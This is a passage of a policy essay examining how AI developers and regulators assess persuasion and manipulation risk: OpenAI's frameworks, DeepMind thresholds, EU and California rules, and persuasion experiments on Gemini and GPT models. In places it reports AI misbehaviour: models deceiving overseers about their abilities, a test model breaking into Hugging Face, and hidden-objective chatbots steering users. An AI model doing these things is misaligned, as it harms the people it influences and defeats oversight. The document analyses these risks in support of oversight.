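Still, OpenAI says its research categories are partly for capabilities that need more study before anyone can measure them rigorously. If measurability was the criterion that persuasion failed, the natural decision would have been to move it to the research list.

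**Severe.** At today's level, persuasion probably fails this criterion unless a campaign reaches a very large number of people. At the Critical level, it would be hard to deny that severe harm is plausible. The financial threshold is also easier to reach than it sounds when a whole country is affected. The American economy produces roughly $30 trillion a year, so a government that won office through manipulation and then reduced output by 1% would do about $300 billion of damage in a year. Proving that the manipulation decided the election would be very difficult, but OpenAI requires only a plausible scenario.

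OpenAI counts an outcome as **net new** if people could not previously have achieved it at the same scale, at the same cost, or with the same resources. AI persuasion can therefore qualify even though propaganda is ancient and demagogues have started wars without AI. Suppose a canvasser earns $20 an hour and talks to four people an hour. Ten million conversations would then cost $50 million and occupy 1,250 canvassers for a year. A chatbot that could do the same for five cents a conversation would cost $500,000. A large government could already afford the canvassers, so the chatbot would give it little that was new, but the criterion seems to be met for a small extremist group that could not afford them. Persuasion at the Critical level would be new for everyone, since no human can do it.

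Mowshowitz thinks the only technical ground on which OpenAI could have excluded persuasion is its criterion that a harm be instantaneous or irremediable. He sees the sense in the criterion, because preparing for a harm is less urgent if people can deal with it after it starts. But he objects that people who have been persuaded will not want to undo what happened, and will resist anyone who tries. A model at the Critical level could also convince people, and perhaps other AI systems, that it was not at that level.

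The experiments support OpenAI's decision for today's persuasion, since most of the effect faded within months and quick corrections undid false beliefs. But if a persuader had already won over the officials and journalists who would normally correct those beliefs, they might not do so.

The wording of the criterion also supports Mowshowitz's side, because it applies to the harmful outcome, not the process leading to it. A persuader might spend two years pushing a government toward war, but people would feel the harm as soon as the war began. A manipulated election is different because voters can usually replace the winner later, unless the winner has abolished elections.

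OpenAI's decision is weak evidence against premise 4, the claim that a system equipped to deceive and manipulate is dangerous. OpenAI could reasonably have found persuasion too hard to measure, or today's persuasion too easy to reverse. Neither finding would mean that a system able to persuade hostile governments is safe.

### Persuasion without deception

The research categories in version 2 still cover some of what the first framework included under persuasion. Long-range autonomy, which means carrying out a long and harmful plan without human direction, includes tricking people if the plan requires it. Another, undermining safeguards, includes deception. OpenAI therefore stopped tracking how well models sway the public but said it would keep studying how they might mislead the people overseeing them.

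Stein-Perlman broadly agrees with that choice of priorities. He writes that removing persuasion "seems right to me" because he is not very worried about AI changing people's views, which OpenAI had concentrated on. He is somewhat worried about manipulation and deception.

Whether persuasion can be separated from deception is less clear, because GPT-4o was about as good at promoting conspiracy theories as at debunking them. If they can't be separated, a persuasion test also provides some information about a model's ability to deceive, which OpenAI gave up when it stopped tracking persuasion. However, fooling developers for months takes further skills that a short chat doesn't test. OpenAI would learn more about that danger from tests designed for those skills than from measuring how far voters shift on housing policy.

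Stein-Perlman also doubts that the research categories will achieve much. It is unclear whether or when OpenAI will measure them, and it has promised to publish test results only for the tracked categories. He adds that the category on undermining safeguards does not seem to connect to the framework's section on misaligned models. The part of persuasion that worries him most may therefore get less attention than its place on the list suggests.

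### Other reactions

Several critics Goldman and Kahn quote were more worried about society than about AI takeover. Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics at the Brookings Institution and other organizations, said the decision "ignores context". She argued that persuasion may be existentially dangerous to individuals such as children and people who know little about AI, and in authoritarian states. Much of this harm would fall below OpenAI's threshold, since a chatbot could ruin many lives without killing thousands of people. She is therefore partly disputing the threshold itself. OpenAI would answer that other parts of its safety work deal with lesser harms.

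Oren Etzioni, who founded an organization that fights AI-manipulated media, called it a mistake to downgrade deception as a risk when language models are becoming more persuasive. He wondered whether OpenAI was "simply focused on chasing revenues". Nothing OpenAI has published shows that this was the motive. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology said it would be troubling if companies gave risks a lower priority just as AI systems seemed close to posing them, a concern that applies whatever OpenAI's motive was.

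The timing gives her some support. OpenAI had rated several models Medium, one step below the level that would have blocked a release. Shortly before the decision, it had released the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, which was much more persuasive in the later UK experiment than an earlier version of the same size. There is no public sign that any model had reached High, but removing the category meant OpenAI would not have to decide whether its next model had.

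The anonymous researcher gave the fullest defense. Persuasion was hard to test, and it seemed to this researcher more amorphous and ambivalent than the risk that AI will help someone carry out a chemical attack or a cyberattack, so terms of service seemed a reasonable way to handle it. This argument has some merit, because whether persuasion is good or bad depends largely on what the user wants. But biology and hacking have good uses too, and OpenAI says that some of the greatest benefits of AI will come from the capabilities it tracks. Good uses are a reason to choose safeguards carefully, but they don't show that measuring the ability is pointless.

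Shyam Krishna, who leads AI policy research at RAND Europe, was more neutral. He suggested that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators, or for its own rules on how people use its models. He said AI's persuasiveness in politics was "still a contested issue". The large experiments published since then have settled part of that question, at least for short conversations, but OpenAI has not said whether they affect its decision.

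### The Frontier Governance Framework

Manipulation returned to OpenAI's safety documents on May 28, 2026, when the company published its *Frontier Governance Framework*. The document explains how OpenAI meets its obligations under California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models. It covers four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, weapons such as biological and nuclear ones, loss of control over AI, and harmful manipulation. It does not replace the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) described in the announcement as still the foundation of how it manages the most serious risks.

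OpenAI defines harmful manipulation as the "strategic distortion of human behavior". Its examples are influence operations, election interference, and other coordinated campaigns to manipulate public opinion or undermine democracy. The bar for harm is also far lower than in the Preparedness Framework. A foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in losses, in a single incident is enough to meet it. A manipulation campaign could do that much harm while causing far less than the Framework's hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

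Manipulation is on OpenAI's list, but OpenAI treats it differently from the other three risks. For each of those, it estimates how likely and how severe the harm could be, and sorts models into three tiers. For cyberattacks, the tiers run from help that anyone could find in public to a model that finds and exploits serious flaws by itself. OpenAI has no tiers for manipulation and makes no such estimates, saying it is still in the early stages of developing an approach. It calls its approach "exploratory" and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing a model beforehand.

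The newness of the subject can't fully explain the missing tiers for manipulation. OpenAI wrote tiers for loss of control even though it says most of them are exploratory too. Those tiers include deception, with a first tier for models that deceive people in narrow situations when heavily prompted and a second for models that can reliably avoid detection. OpenAI could have written similar provisional tiers for manipulation, perhaps starting from the four levels it used in 2023.

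OpenAI says it reviews the tiers for each kind of risk when deciding whether the remaining danger is acceptable. Manipulation has no tiers, so it is hard to see how a test result for it could stop a release. OpenAI could still hold back a model that alarmed its staff, but it has not said in advance what should cause alarm.

Monitoring has advantages against influence operations. The Chinese and Russian campaigns failed mainly because they attracted few listeners, and a laboratory test can't measure whether a campaign will attract them. Investigators who watch real accounts can see who is posting, how much and on whose behalf. Monitoring is less suited to catching a model that manipulates one powerful person. Those conversations might look exactly like good advice until the advice turned out to be false, and by then the model might have done the damage.

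### The rewrite announced in August 2026

During testing in the summer of 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI also found early evidence that another model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. On August 18, OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would develop the Preparedness Framework further. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI no longer thought the framework, most of which dates from 2023, fit the systems it was building.

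The episode shows how much can depend on whether OpenAI tracks a capability. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold. It also began monitoring more of its models' activity, which takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. The cybersecurity threshold wasn't the only reason for these measures, since OpenAI would have had to respond to the break-in anyway. But the threshold gave OpenAI a level to compare Astra with, and reaching it triggered stricter security. OpenAI has no such threshold for a model that makes a similar leap in persuasion.

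The August announcement covers monitoring, alignment and security, and does not mention persuasion. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had reached Critical for cybersecurity, and its reference to the Preparedness Framework still pointed to the April 2025 announcement. On November 18, OpenAI published a longer account of its precautions, *Managing frontier AI risk*. It is organized around containing models during research, testing and monitoring them inside the company, and protecting against misuse and misalignment after release. As of early December 2026, OpenAI does not appear to have published a third version of the framework or brought persuasion back as a tracked or research category.

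The monitoring introduced in August might eventually be useful against manipulation too. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. For now, the system looks for things like stolen data and attempts to defeat safeguards. Manipulation would be harder to recognize because an investigator would have to judge whether the model had been fair to the person it was talking to, whereas it can usually check whether a model had permission to open a file.

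## How other developers, regulators and testers treat manipulation

Google DeepMind began tracking a closely related danger, which it calls harmful manipulation, five months after OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced the change on September 22, 2025, in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*. European regulators also treat manipulation as a large-scale risk, while California's law on frontier AI leaves it out.

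### Google DeepMind's threshold

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) sets out how the company manages severe risks from its most capable models. Its strictest rules apply once a model reaches a critical capability level, the point at which it could create a heightened risk of severe harm without safeguards. A model reaches the level for manipulation if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" while interacting with people, and if this could reasonably lead to severe harm beyond what would happen without generative AI. The framework doesn't quantify severe harm or list the high-stakes contexts, so outsiders can't tell exactly where the threshold is.

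The threshold covers misuse, in which someone uses a manipulative model against other people. Google DeepMind (2026) later specified that the threshold concerns direct interactions between people and AI, so propaganda that a model drafts for someone else to post seems to fall outside it. A separate part of the framework, on stealth and situational awareness, covers a misaligned model that deceives its own developers.

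If a model reaches the threshold, the company has to write a safety case, an argument with evidence that its safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level. It can't release the model to the public until an internal governance body accepts the argument, but it can keep developing the model and using it internally. The reviewers may consider whether a rival already offers an equally manipulative model with weaker safeguards, since another release would then add little risk. Defenders of an AI persuader use the same marginal-risk reasoning, which has the weakness that every developer can justify a release by pointing to the others.

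The company also has to protect the model from theft, though only at a fairly low security level. It says it didn't go higher because harm from manipulation would develop slowly and society can defend itself against large-scale misuse. OpenAI may have reasoned similarly when it stopped tracking persuasion, since it tracks only risks whose harm is instantaneous or irremediable.

The April 2026 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* has the same threshold but stronger security, meant to stop insiders and well-resourced criminal groups. It also introduced lower warning levels for less extreme harm, with one each for weapons and stealth but none for manipulation. DeepMind still calls the manipulation threshold exploratory and says it may change substantially.

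### Results for Gemini

A DeepMind representative, asked what Google was doing to limit the danger, pointed to a new set of tests in Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes the main one, a study of 610 people in the UK. Of these, 421 talked to an AI that was told to persuade them and given a list of manipulative tactics it could use. The other 189 read flashcards with common arguments. The researchers compared how many people in each group changed their views, donated to a related cause or signed a petition.

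Gemini 3 Pro did better than the flashcards on most measures, but not significantly better than Gemini 2.5 Pro. It used manipulative tactics more often than the older model but apparently wasn't more effective. The company concluded that the model was not close even to the alert threshold, an earlier warning line.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reports that the model's largest effect on beliefs was an odds ratio of 3.6 against the non-AI baseline, the same as for Gemini 3 Pro. The practical size of that effect depends on how many people changed their minds in the baseline group, who read flashcards. If 20% of them did, an odds ratio of 3.6 would mean that 47% of those who talked to the AI did. If only 2% of them did, the figure for the AI group would be about 7%. The model card doesn't give the odds ratio that would trigger an alert, so readers can't judge how close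 the model came to it. In August, Google DeepMind (2026) reported that neither Gemini 3.1 Pro nor Gemini 3.7 Flash had reached any of its levels.

### The European code and California's law

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks that developers must always assess. The same four appear in OpenAI's governance framework. The code covers strategically distorting people's behavior or beliefs by targeting large populations or high-stakes decision-makers through persuasion, deception or personalized messages. It specifically mentions long conversations and cases where people can't reasonably detect the influence. An AI persuader could target large populations or high-stakes decision-makers, so whether the code covered it would depend on whether its influence counted as distortion.

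Signing the code is voluntary, but it gives developers a way to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories agree to test their models for each of the four risks, decide before release whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and report to the EU's AI Office. They also agree to define measurable tiers for each risk, including at least one the model has not reached. DeepMind's critical level is such a tier. OpenAI has no tiers for manipulation, so its approach appears to fall short of the code's wording.

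The AI Act bans manipulation that uses subliminal techniques or exploits people's vulnerabilities, but only if it causes significant harm or is likely to, as Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) note in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*. The researchers, who work at DeepMind, think developers should also look for manipulation that fails, because trying to get around people's judgment wrongs them even if nobody changes their mind.

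California's law, in force since January 2026, is about catastrophic risk, which it defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading its developer's or user's control, or, without meaningful human oversight, carrying out a cyberattack or doing something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

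Mass persuasion is not on that list. A model that persuaded an engineer to let it escape could be covered because it had evaded control, and one that defrauded people of a billion dollars might be covered as theft. A campaign that misled an entire electorate would not be covered, even if the new government did great damage. The section on manipulation in OpenAI's governance framework therefore reflects the European code, not California's law.

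### Anthropic, Meta and xAI

In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic acknowledged that highly persuasive models could be risky but said it did not yet understand the capability well enough to make commitments about it. Anthropic has since signed the European code, so it has to assess manipulation for the EU whatever its own policy covers. Meta refused to sign the code, and its February 2025 framework covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, but not persuasion.

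xAI signed only the part of the code on safety and security, and it does test for manipulation. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) warns that models with superhuman skill at manipulating beliefs could run large disinformation campaigns or erode a society's ability to work out what is true. The company's only reported test of this is a word game called MakeMeSay, which Grok 4.20 won 8% of the time. xAI concluded that the model does not pose significant risks from advanced persuasion.

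### Ratings and games

MakeMeSay was one of the tests OpenAI used when it still tracked persuasion. One model has to get another to say a secret codeword without saying it first. If the codeword is "lemon", for example, the first model might start a conversation about fish recipes. It loses if the other model guesses the codeword or hasn't said it after 15 turns.

Winning MakeMeSay takes some skill at steering a conversation and hiding a purpose, so the game is relevant to manipulation. But the other player is an AI, and it doesn't have to change its mind about anything. xAI argues that a model that does badly at such a simple game is unlikely to be dangerous. But xAI's own earlier model, Grok 4, won only 13% of its games and still raised people's belief in conspiracy theories by 20.9 points in the experiment by Costello and colleagues. A low score at MakeMeSay is therefore not good evidence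 that a model is bad at persuading people.

In MakeMePay, another of OpenAI's games, a model playing a con artist tries to get a donation from an AI that has $100. OpenAI reported in February 2025 that GPT-4.5 got money in 57% of conversations, partly by asking for just two or three dollars. A different OpenAI model succeeded less often but collected more in total, so the models' ranking depended on whether OpenAI measured success rate or total money collected.

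OpenAI also compared its models' arguments with those people made on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where users invite others to argue against their opinions. The models wrote replies to posts from the forum, and human raters scored how persuasive these were compared with users' replies. In early 2025, GPT-4o, o1 and o3-mini all ranked between the 80th and 90th percentiles, so a reply by one of these models had an 80% to 90% chance of being rated more persuasive than a randomly chosen human reply. OpenAI regarded the 95th percentile as clearly superhuman.

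This test is cheap to run, but it measures whether an argument looks persuasive to a rater, not whether it changes anyone's mind. The score is also a percentile, so it can't go above 100. A model slightly better than every forum user would get the same score as one that could persuade a government to sign a treaty, so the test would stop being useful when the danger became serious.

Other tests replace the human listener with an AI. *CogManip* (2026) tests 13 models for manipulative behavior, using GPT-4o to play the user and another copy of GPT-4o to judge the conversation. Simulated users let researchers run thousands of conversations quickly. But Akbulut and colleagues found that Gemini used manipulative tactics more often with simulated users than with real people, probably because the two behave differently.

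### Belief change in real people

Akbulut and colleagues ran nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants gave their views on a public policy, divided money between a safe and a risky investment fund, or chose between two food supplements. They then either talked to Gemini for at least five turns or read cards that favored one side, and gave their views again.

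To see whether people would act on their new views, the researchers gave them choices that seemed to have real consequences. In the policy studies, for example, participants could say that they wanted to sign a petition and give up part of a $3 bonus as a donation. (The petitions and charities were invented, as the researchers explained afterwards.)

Researchers gave two versions of Gemini the same hidden goal. They told the first to use manipulative tactics and the second not to deceive anyone or make things up. An AI judge looked for eight tactics in the policy conversations, including appeals to fear, false promises and false urgency. It found at least one in 30.3% of the first version's messages and in 8.8% of the second's.

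Despite this difference, the two versions had similar effects on people's views about policy. Both were more likely than the cards to strengthen or reverse people's opinions and to interest them in a petition, but neither led to significantly more donations. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less persuasion, and attacks on other groups with more. These are only correlations, but they suggest that someone building an AI persuader for a public campaign could forbid most manipulative tactics without losing much persuasive effect. However, forbidding deception did not eliminate these tactics, and both versions argued for only one side.

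The results varied greatly by subject. Gemini was most effective on investments and least effective on supplements, where the version told not to deceive strengthened people's preferences less than the cards did. The researchers presented the supplement cards as focus-group reviews, which may have made them unusually convincing. Results in India also differed from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, so a developer can't assume that a model with little effect on British voters would have little effect on Indian ones. Nobody has run a comparable study on ministers.

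### Whether a model will try

A persuasive model does less harm if it refuses to argue for terrible things. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models would try to persuade people on subjects such as radicalization and child sexual abuse. It measured only whether the models tried, not whether the attempts would work.

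In August 2025, Kowal and colleagues found that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google almost always agreed to argue for conspiracy theories and controversial opinions, and less often for clearly harmful positions. By February 2026, newer GPT and Claude models almost never complied on the extreme topics. Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request to persuade, even without tricks to get around its safeguards.

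Gemini 3 Pro was the most willing to attempt harmful persuasion even though Google DeepMind has a manipulation threshold, while OpenAI's models mostly refused even though OpenAI had stopped tracking persuasion. The threshold is based on capability, and Gemini 3 Pro was below it, so Google DeepMind's framework didn't require special safeguards. Google DeepMind also reported a more reassuring test, in which outside testers sent Gemini 3 Pro about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as extremism and threats to democracy and rarely got an overtly harmful answer. The two tests evidently used different prompts or different standards, which is a reason not to rely on either alone.

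A refusal test also misses manipulation that nobody openly asks for. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) cites an experiment by Sabour and colleagues in which chatbots with hidden objectives steered people toward harmful financial and emotional decisions without being told which tactics to use. A request for help choosing a savings account looks harmless, so training a model to refuse requests for extremist propaganda would not teach it to refuse this one.

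### What a test before release can miss

The best argument for OpenAI's preference for monitoring over pre-release testing is that an effect too small for a test to detect can matter when millions of people use the model. With groups of 421 and 189 people, as in the Gemini 3 Pro study, the difference between two rates near 50% has a margin of error of about nine percentage points. A study of that size could easily miss a two-point effect, but the same effect among the million people texted in Wisconsin could have decided a close election.

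A larger study would reduce the margin of error but wouldn't show how many people a propagandist could reach or how those people would influence one another. Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only one-to-one conversations, and that this only partly addresses concerns about manipulation of groups and whole societies. They also had to use invented funds and supplements, because doing participants real harm would have been unethical.

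Manipulation in a long relationship is even harder to test for. The people in these studies talked to the AI once. An AI companion or adviser might gain someone's trust over a year and abuse it only once, and a company that releases a new model every few months can't wait a year for the results.

Defenders of testing can reply that monitoring is also seriously limited, because it lacks a control group. If a user becomes more hostile to a treaty after months of talking to a chatbot, analysts can't tell from the logs whether the chatbot or the news caused the change. An experiment can measure the effect of one conversation, and analysts can then roughly estimate, before anyone is harmed, the effect of a campaign that holds a million of them.

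Monitoring also depends on the developer's control of the model. If someone steals the weights, or the developer publishes them, other people can run the model where the developer can't see it, and nobody can recall it. In those cases, a test before release is the developer's last chance to measure how manipulative the model is. This matters especially for a system trained to be as persuasive as possible, because thieves would get the finished persuader.

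Akbulut and colleagues also argue for testing on the grounds that developers can reliably measure a model's behavior before release, even when they can't measure its effects on society. They had hoped that manipulative tactics might predict which models would succeed in manipulating people, but they found no consistent link. Counting tactics can therefore show that a model behaves badly, but not how dangerous it is.

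Developers could partly address the problem of long relationships by studying older models for a year or more and using short tests to check whether each new model is more persuasive than those models. That would work only if a model's effect in one conversation predicts its effect over a year, and nobody yet knows whether it does.
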